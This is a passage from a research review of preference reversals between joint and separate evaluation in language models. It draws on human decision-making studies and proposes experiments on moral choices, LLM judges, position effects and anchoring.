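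The researchers stress that the rankings were weak and unstable, but 36 of the 60 sets of choices fit a ranking, which is far more than chance would produce. If a model picked a favourite in each pair by tossing a coin, there would be 2²¹ equally likely patterns, and only 5,040 of them (about 0.24%) would correspond to a ranking of the seven principles. The models' choices therefore have a lot of structure within each set.

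The structure was much less stable between sets. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, physical care went from first to second from last in Grok's ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results matched across the two orders at only three of the six severity levels.

Averaging each model's answers over severity and order hid most of this variation. In the averages, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking in any separate set. Even the agreement at the top and bottom is hard to interpret, because people had rated the physical-care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations at every severity level.

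The poor result for mixtures does not necessarily contradict the findings of Chawla and colleagues. They tested whether a mixture predicts choices better than a single ordering, while the test with seven principles measured whether a mixture can reproduce all 21 probabilities in a set. A mixture could predict choices better than a single ordering and still fail this stricter test. The models in the stricter test also ran without reasoning, so its results may not hold for models that reason before they choose.

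### Human moral judgments in both modes

People's moral judgments can also change between joint and separate evaluation. In the dispute between neighbours, which is partly a question of fairness, most people favoured the equal split only when they judged settlements one at a time.

*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam, Greene and Bazerman, 2009) presented two versions of a scenario about a drug company. In one, the company raises the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. In the other, it sells the drug to a smaller company, which raises the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the company more harshly for raising the price itself. People who compared the two no longer favoured the sale, which cost patients more. Bazerman, Gino and colleagues later recommended joint evaluation to stop immediate emotional reactions from dominating moral decisions.

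The "want" and "should" account supports that advice for people, but comparison doesn't guarantee a better moral judgment. The neighbours who accepted the unequal settlement may have reasoned more carefully, or they may just have found the extra $100 easier to notice.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas in which someone could follow a moral rule or break it. Nobody saw two versions of the same dilemma. People were 10.5 percentage points more likely to favour breaking the rule when the dilemma included vivid descriptions of suffering, 12.2 points more likely when it involved someone close to them instead of a stranger, and 8.3 points more likely when it spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. Most of the 22 language models that Sauter and Schirmer tested responded more to benefits than to emotion or closeness.

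This design combines joint and separate evaluation. Each person or model compares the two actions side by side but sees only one version of the story. If comparison weakens emotional reactions, the effect of the vivid description should shrink when the same person or model sees both versions. Sauter and Schirmer's survey did not test this.

### Asking a moral question alone

No published experiment appears to have presented the same moral items to a language model both alone and side by side on the same response scale. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It uses 1,079 dilemmas written with the help of GPT-4o, each with six possible actions based on different moral principles. A model first decided whether to take each action when it was the only option, then chose between actions in groups of two, three and six. Covering all these combinations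 takes 6 + 15 + 20 + 1 = 42 questions per dilemma.

GPT-4o rarely chose actions based on sanctity when it had alternatives, but accepted them fairly often when they were presented alone. Llama 3 70B often chose actions based on authority from a group but rejected them when they were presented alone. Both results can occur without a preference reversal, since a model can accept all six actions and still rank sanctity last, or reject all six and still rank authority first.

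Khan and colleagues compared two kinds of rating, using cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Models rated either how strongly they preferred one letter to another or how likely they would be to select each candidate. The results differed significantly at the 1% level for three of six cultural dimensions. But the two scales had different meanings, and both tasks presented the letters in pairs, so the difference isn't clearly an effect of joint versus separate evaluation.

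With small changes, some existing experiments could provide the missing comparison between joint and separate evaluation. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), a model sees three versions of a situation together and rates how acceptable each one is, from 1 to 7. The instructions are to rate each version independently, but also to compare the emotional versions with the original. Putting each version in its own prompt, without the request to compare, would provide the separate condition on the same scale. *Value Entanglement* (2026) uses moral ratings from −10 to +10 collected in random batches of ten sentences. Researchers could compare these with ratings of one sentence at a time.

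Separate moral questions are easy to write. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) presents one dilemma and asks whether the main character's behaviour is acceptable or unacceptable. A rating would give more detail. Ji and colleagues discuss a scenario in which a man secretly votes against his wife in a local beauty pageant. In separate evaluation, a prompt would contain only that scenario and ask how wrong the act is, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Each repeat rating and each other scenario would need a fresh context.

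The joint prompt would show two scenarios and ask for a rating of each on the same scale. With seven violations, one for each moral principle, collecting 20 separate ratings of each would take 140 requests. Presenting each of the 21 pairs 20 times in each order would take another 840. The experimenter could then calculate 21 mode gaps without changing the scale.

Averages of separate ratings would always form a ranking, apart from ties, because numbers can't form a cycle. An experimenter therefore couldn't treat the absence of cycles as evidence that separate evaluation measures values better. It would be more useful to check, for each pair, whether joint and separate evaluation rank the same option higher.

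The same approach would help with the dispute over lives in different countries. A prompt could ask how good it would be to save 100 lives in Japan, without mentioning another country, and a second could ask the same about the United States. Equal ratings on a fine enough scale would suggest that forced choices had made a weak or non-existent preference look strong. Consistently different ratings would suggest that GPT-4o has a real preference that its neutral answers did not show.

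## Why the two modes disagree in language models

In four of the five cases, joint and separate answers clearly differed. In the fifth, moral choice, nobody seems to have collected separate answers on a matching scale. Most of the experiments changed the response scale along with the mode, so the differences could have several causes.

| Case | Was mode isolated from scale? | Did the rank reverse, or only the magnitude change? | Did the evaluability predictions hold? |
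|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | Yes, though the list also changed the format of the reply | Only the magnitude changed | Separate ratings were nearly flat, as predicted; the other three predictions are untested |
| Gambles and purchases | No for gambles; more nearly for flights, apartments and hotels, where every answer was in dollars | Prices often contradicted choices for gambles; reversals were rare for purchases | The gap for gambles ran in the wrong direction; purchases were not a test |
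| Job candidates | Not in the main comparison of choices with ratings | Mostly magnitude, since women did slightly better in both modes | No fair test; names gained weight in joint evaluation, unlike in people |
| LLM judges | Rarely; the main exception graded two answers in one prompt | Some reversals, when the worse answer was more appealing | Partly; grading guidelines helped separate grades more than joint ones |
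| Moral and other values | No | Unknown | Untested |

### Missing reference information

Fewer attributes should be hard to judge in isolation for language models than for people, because the models' training text covers the usual range of salaries, exam scores and many other things. But a model may not use that information when it rates a single option.

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the 2024 performance of every S&P 500 chief executive from 1 to 5, either alone or in random groups of three or five. In one version, each number stood for a fifth of the executives, so about 20% should have got a 1. The model gave a 1 to only 0.2% when it rated them alone and 0.8% when it rated them in groups of five.

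The group ratings were significantly more spread out, even though the bottom of the scale stayed nearly empty. GPT-5-mini was presumably trained on a lot of text about these companies, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the bunching. Training may also have made it unlikely to give real, named people low ratings.

A second experiment avoided that problem by using 540 invented job applications, which GPT-5-mini wrote to five levels of quality. A separate instance of the model then rated them on a scale with labels such as "meets expectations". Its ratings differed from the intended level by about 0.75 points on average when it rated applications separately, and by about 0.51 when it rated them in groups of five. Comparison raised the average rating of executives but lowered that of applications. That makes sense if the model gives executives middling ratings and applications generous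 ones when it has nothing to compare them with.

In a third experiment, the model rated workers one at a time on how many images they had transcribed correctly on one page. The prompt gave all workers' average score (42.5%) and the standard deviation (15.5 points). When the scale asked which fifth of the workers each person belonged to, the ratings no longer bunched in the middle or near the top. With the ordinary labels, 56.5% of workers still got the middle rating. The average and standard deviation show how a worker compares with others, but not how good a performance has to be to exceed expectations.

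This supports the prediction that reference information will improve separate judgments, but doesn't test it directly. Rilke and Sliwka didn't run a version without the average and standard deviation, and the workers' scores were easier to judge than a job application.

To test whether missing information causes the mode gap, an experimenter could add an average to both the joint and the separate prompts. For half the questions the average would fall between the two options, and for the other half it would lie below both. If missing information is the cause, only an average between the options should shrink the gap much. If both kinds shrink it equally, the extra number may just be making the model use more of the scale. To find out whether the model has knowledge it isn't using, the experimenter could ask it to state the normal range before it gives a separate rating.

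### Scores that hide small differences

A model may be able to tell two options apart but give both an 8. GPT-5 did something like this with many of the answers in Landesberg's study.

An evaluator can test this explanation by keeping the options in separate prompts and making the scores finer, for example by averaging many scores for each option. If the finer scores agree with the joint choices, coarse scoring caused the gap, but if the gap remains, it has another cause.

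*Pairwise or Pointwise?* averaged the possible scores from 1 to 7, weighted by the probability each judge gave them. Whole-number scores alone are therefore less likely to explain why distracting features flipped far fewer scores than comparisons. However, most equally good answers still got identical scores. Either the judges must have put nearly all their probability on a single score, in which case averaging recovers little, or the experimenters must have rounded the averages.

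### A negligible cue becomes a tie-breaker

When a question doesn't allow a tie, something trivial may determine the answer. This probably happened with the résumés that hinted at a candidate's ethnic background.

Evidence from shopping choices seems to fit. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one, and described the circumstances of the purchase in each prompt. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the description encouraged enjoyment, such as buying a treat, as when the description was practical. The descriptions had the largest effects when the choice was otherwise uncertain.

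But that pattern doesn't require a tie-breaker. Suppose a cue adds 0.5 to an option's advantage on the kind of utility scale that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, with the denominator set to 1. If the two options are otherwise equal, the favored option's share of choices rises from 50% to 69%. If that option is already 1.5 ahead, its share rises only from 93% to 98%. The cue has the same weight in both cases, but it changes fewer choices in the second.

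A better test would vary the difference in quality between the options in small steps, with and without a tie option, and estimate the cue's effect in utility units. The cue would have an effect only when the options were nearly equal if it were just a tie-breaker, but about the same effect at every step if the model treated it as a reason to prefer an option.

### Position effects

Position effects occur only in joint prompts, so they can create a mode gap even if a model's preferences are the same in both modes. Suppose a model ranks A above B in 80% of separate comparisons. In joint evaluation, it picks the first option half the time regardless of content, and otherwise favours A 80% of the time. With both orders used equally often, A's joint share is

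0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%

The mode gap is −15 points. If the evaluator always puts A second, A's joint share is 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 80% = 40%, which looks like a preference reversal.

A gap that has the same sign and a similar size in both orders can't be due mainly to position. It also helps to separate the effect of order from that of the letters labelling the options, which an evaluator can do by sometimes labelling the first option B and the second A. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows that two models can have the same overall letter bias even though one often changes its answer when the options move and the other rarely does.

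Position may affect a model's choice more when the options are about equally good. Won and colleagues asked two Claude models eight questions of taste, such as which café name or melody was better. On their scale from 0 (an even split) to 1, Opus scored 0.03 on these questions, compared with 0.34 on the value dilemmas. The low score could reflect a position effect or a real lack of preference.

When each option appears first equally often, position effects of this kind pull joint shares towards 50%. Coarse scores pull separate shares towards 50% too, and a tie-breaker matters only when the options are nearly tied. None of these three can easily explain why a model clearly ranks B first when it judges the options separately but A first when it sees both. Missing reference information, the response scale or recognition are more likely causes of that reversal.

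### The scale draws attention to one attribute

Scale compatibility, the leading explanation for the gambles, holds that a request for a price gives extra weight to the amount to win.

A price list can test this. The model chooses between one gamble and each of a series of sure amounts, such as $3, $4 and $5, with each choice in a fresh context. The amount at which it switches gives the value of the gamble, although the model never states a price. The other gamble doesn't appear, so the model still evaluates the two separately. If the long shot loses its advantage over the likely win, asking for a price probably caused that advantage. If the advantage remains, seeing each gamble alone becomes a more plausible explanation, though the sure amounts still draw some attention to dollars.

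Showing all the sure amounts in one prompt could change the answers again. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe studies that test this in people by asking the same question both alone and as one row of a list.

A model's answers may also change for different reasons than a person's would. Sun and colleagues tested ten models against a theory that people care more about quality and less about price when they think of a purchase as a treat. They varied price and quality to estimate how much each affected the models' choices. Only 26% of the combinations of model and type of description showed both predicted changes, and 12% showed the reverse of both.

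Every model preferred lower prices and higher quality, so the models' choices weren't just erratic. A model's choices can therefore shift in the same direction as people's without the same change in how it weighs the attributes. An experimenter who finds the same reversal as in people would still have to estimate the weights on each response scale to establish that a scale draws attention to one attribute.

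### Recognising a published experiment

A model that has read about a preference reversal may reproduce it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether research findings can influence a model in this way. They showed GPT-4o the abstracts of three papers about loss aversion, then asked it to accept or reject a series of coin-flip bets.

After reading an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, GPT-4o gave answers that implied losses counted 1.79 times as much as equal gains. The figure was 1.04 after an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion, and 1.09 without an abstract. Qwen 2.5 72B showed the same pattern with a smaller difference (1.17 against 1.05).

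The models were instructed to base their answers only on the abstract, so some copying is unsurprising. The results don't show how much a model relies on experiments described in its training data. But in another experiment, a made-up study with 43 participants influenced the models about as much as one with 10,583, which suggests that they copied the finding without weighing the evidence. When GPT-4o answered about all the bets at once instead of one after another, the reported human behaviour affected only its answer about the bet with an equal gain and loss. Recognition might therefore matter more in separate evaluation.

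The clearest test of recognition would be to give models both Hsee's original items and new items with the same structure. No published study seems to have tested a language model on the dinnerware, programmer or dictionary pairs in both modes. Researchers have tested models on the $45 scarf and the $55 coat, but only in separate evaluation, so their results can't show a reversal.

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave the item to GPT-3.5 in about 1,000 separate runs. Like people, the model rated the friend who gave the scarf as more generous. The effect size was 9.25, compared with 0.78 in a large human replication. GPT-3.5 often gave almost the same answer in every run, which makes effect sizes large, so its ratings didn't necessarily differ by twelve times as much as people's. If the standard deviation was about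 0.11, a difference of one point on the scale would be enough to produce this effect size.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, followed the same approach with four other models. At a standard level of randomness in the answers, these were the effect sizes:

- GPT-4o: −8.69
- Qwen 2 7B: −1.16
- Llama 3 8B: −0.45
- Mistral 7B: 0.10

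A negative number means the model rated the friend who gave the coat as more generous. Mistral's effect was also slightly negative at a lower level of randomness.

These results suggest that at least the three models with clearly negative effects were not simply recalling Hsee's finding. They also suggest that the models used reference information differently from people. A model that rates the coat higher may be responding to the $10 difference in price instead of each gift's rank among similar gifts. That would be sensible, and joint evaluation would then have no less-is-better effect to reverse.

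New items need different products and numbers, because a model could still recognise the experiment if only the names changed. To guard against this, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used products that the models could not have seen in training when it tested whether simulated consumers show two known effects of adding an option. If a mode gap appears with Hsee's items but disappears with equivalent new ones, recognition is the likely cause.

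### Decoys and anchors

The results of joint evaluation can depend on what else is in the prompt. In the decoy effect, for example, adding a third option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes people more likely to choose A over B. The review *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024) lists this effect among at least thirteen human-like biases in language models.

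Adding a decoy doesn't always shift choices in the same direction. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025), it raised the share of choices for option A from 15% to 38% for GPT-4o but lowered it from 34% to 14% for GPT-4o mini. These figures are from a condition that gave the models a conscientious personality. Evaluators who find a mode gap with two options therefore can't assume it will stay the same with three.

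Another influence is anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls an estimate towards it. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models factual questions after showing them a number described as random. It was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The size of the effect was

anchoring index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

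If the true answer is 100, the two numbers are 150 and about 67. Estimates of 105 and 95 would give an index of ln(105/95) / ln(150/67) ≈ 0.12. An index of 0 means the random number has no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates change in proportion to it.

The average index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small model running without reasoning, but 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b. In a joint prompt, the figures for one option could act as anchors for another, so the small model's separate and joint estimates should differ more. Showing an irrelevant number before a separate question would help distinguish anchoring from comparison. If the number changes the answer as much as a second option does, the model may not be comparing the options at all.

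### Whether reasoning narrows the gap

In the gamble experiment, the average mode gap was almost a third smaller at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest. Reasoning could help a model work out what a gamble is worth or recall what is normal for an attribute, but it can't create a real difference between two equally good options.

Jhang also measured an effect of evaluation mode without changing the response scale. Models read descriptions of invented people, including a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz. They estimated the probability that he drives a truck, and the probability that he both drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. The second probability can't be higher than the first, but people often judge such combinations more likely when the added detail fits the description.

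The models estimated the probabilities either in separate requests or all in one. Relative to the single statement, the combined statement's estimate was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher in separate requests than in one request. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this difference between modes was 3.37 points at the low reasoning setting and 3.34 at the high one, so there was no sign that more reasoning reduced it.

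However, the difference was already small, so there was little room for improvement. Probabilities may be easy to judge alone, and if so, the evaluability hypothesis would predict a small gap. A joint prompt also makes it easier to notice that the combined statement can't be more likely than either of its parts, and this effect doesn't depend on reference information.

In some experiments, reasoning or written explanations made a model's answers depend more on how the question was asked. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 LLM judges on several criteria, such as truthfulness and safety, either all in one request or in separate requests. Separate requests lowered average macro-F1 by 0.2 points without written explanations and by 3.0 points with them. However, the study separated criteria rather than options, and much of the gain from explanations in joint requests came from judges that had often failed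 to give a valid verdict.

Sun and colleagues found that reasoning could also increase the effect of a shopping description on a model's choices. The evidence on anchoring is mixed too. Jhang cites Huang and colleagues, who found less anchoring in reasoning models, and Lou and Sun, who found that anchoring persisted when models reasoned step by step.

An evaluator could learn more about the gap by asking the same questions jointly and separately at several reasoning settings, with and without reference information. If missing information causes the gap and reasoning helps the model recall that information, adding it should make less difference at higher settings. If reasoning narrows the gap but adding the information makes no difference at any setting, the cause is probably something else, such as calculation errors.

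## Which mode shows what a model values

A model may pick programme A when it sees both programmes but rate programme B higher when it sees each alone. Even an evaluator who can explain this reversal must still decide which ranking, if either, to report as the model's own. Researchers disagree about the same question in people. Some trust joint evaluation because it is better informed, while others trust separate evaluation because it is closer to ordinary experience. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) that neither is reliable.

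### The case for joint evaluation

The case for joint evaluation assumes that a judgment should reflect every attribute that matters. Attributes that are hard to judge get too little weight in separate evaluation. Comparing options makes these attributes usable without distorting anything else, so the joint answer is the one to trust when the modes disagree.

This argument is most convincing when one option is plainly better. The economics blog Conversable Economist describes one of Sunstein's examples, in which one package holds ten valuable baseball cards and another holds ten valuable cards plus three less valuable ones. Inexperienced traders would pay more for the ten cards in separate evaluation and more for the thirteen in joint evaluation. Experienced traders show the same reversal, but more weakly. A buyer can always throw away the three extra cards, so the joint answer is the sensible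 one.

Critics argue that comparison can distort judgments. Most people prefer a dictionary with 20,000 entries to one with 10,000 when they see both. But a larger dictionary is heavier and slower to search, and a Marginal Revolution post (2018) replying to Sunstein suggests that it may be the worse one 95% of the time. In another hypothetical example from the post, a seller advertises a computer screen with 1.073 billion colours against a rival's 16.7 million, but says little about the battery, which lasts six hours instead of eight. Buyers will notice the shorter battery life but may never notice the extra colours.

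The writer of that reply would still take all the information and trust himself to work out what is important, though he admits this may be his own bias. His position is reasonable for someone who knows how they will use a screen, but it is riskier for an LLM judge, as the effect of an assertive tone in the formatting test suggests.

Another objection is that whoever picks the comparison influences the answer. A programme that treats 900 patients looks large next to one that treats 300 and small next to one that treats 2,700. Sunstein points out that sellers can exploit either mode. In separate evaluation, they can show buyers a good feature that is easy to judge and describe a bad one with a figure buyers can't interpret. In joint evaluation, they can get buyers to compare products on a feature that sounds important, whether or not it affects anyone's life. An evaluator who chooses pairs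 of options for a model could skew its answers in the same way by accident.

A defender of joint evaluation could reply that using many comparisons, or stating the full range of patient numbers, would make the result depend less on any one pair. But if stating the range is enough, the evaluator can also state it in a prompt for separate evaluation, so the advantage comes from the information rather than from joint evaluation.

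### The case for separate evaluation

Hsee and Zhang argue for separate evaluation on the grounds that people usually compare options before choosing but then live with only one of them. Comparison can make differences seem more important than they will feel later, which Hsee and Zhang call distinction bias, and this may lead people to choose badly. In their example, someone takes a tedious job at $70,000 over an interesting one at $60,000. The extra $10,000 stands out when the offers are side by side, but the tedium may matter more in daily life.

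The bias should affect differences of degree, such as two good salaries, more than differences between something good and something bad. Hsee and Zhang tested this with 243 students at a Chinese university, using two options:

- recall a failure in your life while eating a 15-gram chocolate
- recall a success in your life while eating a 5-gram chocolate

One group compared the options and chose for other students, aiming to make them as happy as possible. The choosers knew that these students would never hear about the alternative. They also predicted how the students would feel about each memory and each chocolate, on a scale from −4 (extremely unhappy) to +4 (extremely happy). Two other groups each received one option and reported how they felt.

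| | Choosers' prediction for others | What students with one option reported |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a success | 2.13 | 2.29 |
| Recalling a failure | −0.58 | −2.23 |
| Eating the large chocolate | 2.67 | 1.65 |
| Eating the small chocolate | 0.47 | 1.94 |

The choosers expected the size of the chocolate to make a difference of 2.2 points, but it made no significant difference. About 65% of them picked the failure and the large chocolate. Students who received that option rated their overall experience at −0.71, while those who received the success and the small chocolate rated theirs at 2.41.

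The choosers seem to have picked the option they thought would make them happier. When Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more students which option would make others happier, 66% also chose the failure and the large chocolate.

An ordinary preference reversal shows only that two answers differ. This experiment also recorded the students' reported happiness, an outside standard by which the joint choice was a mistake. One weakness of the chocolate ratings is that everyone in the one-option groups who ate the large chocolate was also recalling a failure, which may have made it less enjoyable. That doesn't affect the comparison of overall experience.

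In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's other experiments with 824 online participants. They reproduced the result for the book of poems but not the one for lists of words.

In the original experiment with words, people who compared tasks expected to feel worse after reading 25 negative words than after reading 10 (3.33 against 4.00 on a nine-point scale). People who read only one of the lists felt about the same whichever list it was (4.64 and 4.62). The replication used a copy-and-paste task, which may have affected its results.

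Neither of these experiments involved a choice between options, and a public atlas of replications lists no other attempt to replicate Hsee and Zhang's paper. The claim that comparison makes people expect larger differences is therefore better supported than the claim that it makes them choose badly.

Even if both claims are true, they don't favour separate evaluation in every case. Hsee and Zhang recommend joint evaluation for someone buying a dress for a party, where other guests will compare dresses. They also recommend it for an admissions officer who wants the students with the most academic potential, because the officer's goal isn't a pleasant experience.

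That exception covers many of the questions evaluators ask language models. In a programme that treats 900 patients, each patient experiences only their own treatment, and the 600 extra patients matter whether or not someone who sees only one programme can tell that 900 is a lot. A flat response to the number of patients may describe how it feels to judge one programme alone, but it is a poor guide to how much the patients are worth.

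The outside standard is also missing for models. Hsee and Zhang could compare predictions with the feelings that students later reported. Marks and Vollberg asked models how they would feel about winning £10, but the models never won the money, and it isn't clear what would count as checking their answers.

### Why neither mode may have priority

Sunstein argues that separate evaluation can hide an attribute that is important to people's welfare, while joint evaluation can exaggerate one that isn't. He therefore thinks the right mode depends on the goal, such as helping consumers, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. He considers joint evaluation often better in law and policy. What he calls global evaluation, which roughly means considering all the relevant options and characteristics, would sometimes be much better than either mode, but it is often not feasible.

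This argument works only if some attributes really matter more than others, since otherwise joint evaluation couldn't give an attribute too much weight. A more radical view, common among psychologists who study preference reversals, is that people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, neither mode reveals a ranking that existed beforehand.

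Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from Sunstein's debate with the economist Robert Sugden. Mary was enrolled by default in the cheap Bronze health plan and has no interest in switching. If she would have been just as content with the expensive Gold plan had that been the default, the question of which plan she "really" prefers, apart from any default, may have no answer.

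Shopping choices by language models raise a similar problem. Sun and colleagues found that models already leaned towards the more expensive product when the prompt didn't describe the circumstances. Practical descriptions lowered that product's share of choices in every model, and descriptions that encouraged enjoyment raised it. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the share by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised it by 36%. The prompt without a description is also a way of asking, and real shoppers always have some reason to shop, which is a reason not to treat its result as the true preference.

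Constructed preferences can be consistent, so the fact that models' choices often fit a single scale well doesn't show that their preferences aren't constructed. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found a pattern in people that they call coherent arbitrariness, in which an arbitrary number shifts people's valuations, but each person's choices remain consistent as long as the number stays the same. A language model's joint choices could likewise form a consistent ranking, and separate evaluation could produce a different but equally consistent one.

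If a model shows the same preference in both modes, that preference is harder to attribute to how the question was asked. The models in the gamble experiment were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was better in every way, so at least some of their preferences don't depend on the mode. An evaluator could report only the preferences that hold in both modes.

### A ranking that survives every way of asking

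In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) worked out a rule of this kind for human choices. Under their rule, A is unambiguously better than B for a person only if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. They use this term for features of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how good the outcome is, such as the order of the options, a default, or a number the person happened to see first.

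Suppose the foundation adds programme C, which treats 200 patients a year and has filed its accounts late four times. The model's rankings are:

- Joint evaluation: A, B, C
- Separate evaluation: B, A, C

Both modes put C last, so A and B are each better than C. The modes disagree about A and B, so the rule doesn't rank them. The result is a partial ranking, which tells the foundation to reject C but not which of the other two the model prefers. (Bernheim and Rangel's rule covers only choices, so applying it to separate ratings is an extension.)

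If someone picks an option under any condition the analyst accepts, the rule cannot rank any other available option as unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs.

The ranking also can't contain a cycle, as long as the person would choose something from any set of options. If A were unambiguously better than B, B better than C and C better than A, the person couldn't choose any of them when all three were available. This suggests a way to deal with the cycles that Chawla and colleagues found in models' moral choices. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, but picks A when offered all three, then A is better than B and B is better than C, but A and C are unranked because each was picked once when the other was available.

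Under this cautious approach, each new way of asking can remove a ranking but never add one, so an evaluator who tries enough strange prompts might have no rankings left. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let analysts exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, but ask them to justify each exclusion. Someone who thinks comparison distorts judgments would exclude joint evaluation, and someone who thinks isolated judgments are uninformed would exclude separate evaluation. Having to justify the exclusions makes their disagreement explicit but doesn't settle which mode to exclude.

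"Never" is also too strict for language models, because a model that samples its answers will eventually pick almost any option. An evaluator could instead require A to lead B in both modes by more than sampling error can explain.

### When a preference may depend on the menu

A person can reasonably change their choice when other options appear. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether someone's choices are consistent without looking at something beyond the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

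In Sen's best-known example, a dinner guest can take the last apple from a bowl or take nothing, and she takes nothing. If the bowl had held two apples, she would have taken one. Adding a second apple makes her switch from nothing to an apple she had turned down, which breaks the usual rules of consistent choice. Her behaviour still makes sense, because she likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one.

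The menu can also give the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) discuss in detail in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea. The guest might prefer tea to staying at home, but stay at home if the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option changes what the guest believes about the host.

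Economists have tried to explain such choices without giving up consistency. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that the choices only look inconsistent because the options are described incompletely. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, so the guest never reversed a preference. Bernheim and Rangel warn that if every detail of a situation becomes part of the option, no option appears in two situations, and nobody can infer anything about one choice from another.

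Bossert and Suzumura keep the descriptions simple and list which options a norm forbids in each menu. A consistent chooser then picks the best of the remaining options. Suppose a guest is offered a bowl of apples. If it holds only one, politeness forbids taking it, so she takes nothing. If it holds two, she may take one and does. Both choices fit a single ranking in which she prefers an apple to nothing.

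Both of Sen's examples have counterparts in language models. Seeing 900 patients next to 300 gives a model information about what programmes can achieve. If that information is why it now prefers A, the change is as reasonable as staying at home. A change caused by option order is not reasonable, because the order gives no information about the programmes.

A model comparing lives in different countries might follow a norm against favouring any nationality. Bossert and Suzumura assume that a norm always leaves at least one option open, but this norm rules out both answers in a forced choice between two nationalities. The model's answer is therefore weak evidence of how it would act when it could follow the norm. Such a norm may be why GPT-4o always chose "No preference" when that option was available.

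### What a model's "real value" could be

Someone who asks which mode shows a model's real values could mean several things by "real".

A model may contain a stable quantity that represents how good an outcome is and helps produce its answers in both modes. Joint and separate evaluation would then be imperfect measurements of that quantity, and a gap between them would mean that at least one was biased. To support this view, researchers would need to find a quantity that stays the same whether or not the prompt includes another option, and show that changing it shifts joint choices and separate ratings in the same direction.

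A value could also be a disposition to act. On this view, a model values patients' recovery if it tends to do things that help patients recover, and the better mode is the one that better predicts those actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points to a difficulty with this test. It compares preferences from one-off choice tasks with those that models show in strategic interactions. Its account of behaviour includes a model's bias towards repetition, how far ahead it plans and how much it discounts the future, none of which applies to a one-off choice. A model could therefore have the same preferences in both settings and still act differently.

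On the least demanding view, a statement about a model's values only summarises its answers. Bernheim and Rangel similarly treat human preferences as constructs that help economists organise what they know about behaviour and predict choices. On this view the two modes don't conflict, but the evaluator has to say which questions the summary covers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how the researchers asked. Forced choices alone are not enough evidence for a claim about a model's values in general.

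The view of values as dispositions matters most in practice, because most people who worry about what AI systems value are worried about what the systems will do. This view is also the easiest to test.

### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, from June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes that they choose in pairwise comparisons. They first fitted utilities to these choices for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The outcomes were political policies or saved lives, and the lives varied by nationality, religion or animal species. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the models' choices on comparisons left out of the fitting.

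The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman wrote the prompts in matched pairs, with one offering an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third.

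Three LLM judges compared the two entries in both orders, without being told which outcome the writer had been offered. The majority verdict decided each of the 8,400 pairs, with ties excluded from the analysis. If the preferred outcomes had motivated the models, the entries written for those outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time.

A null result could also mean that the models always wrote equally well or that the judges couldn't tell good entries from better ones. Zhou and Ackerman therefore tried other changes to the prompt:

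| Prompt | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a preferred outcome | Offers a less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% |
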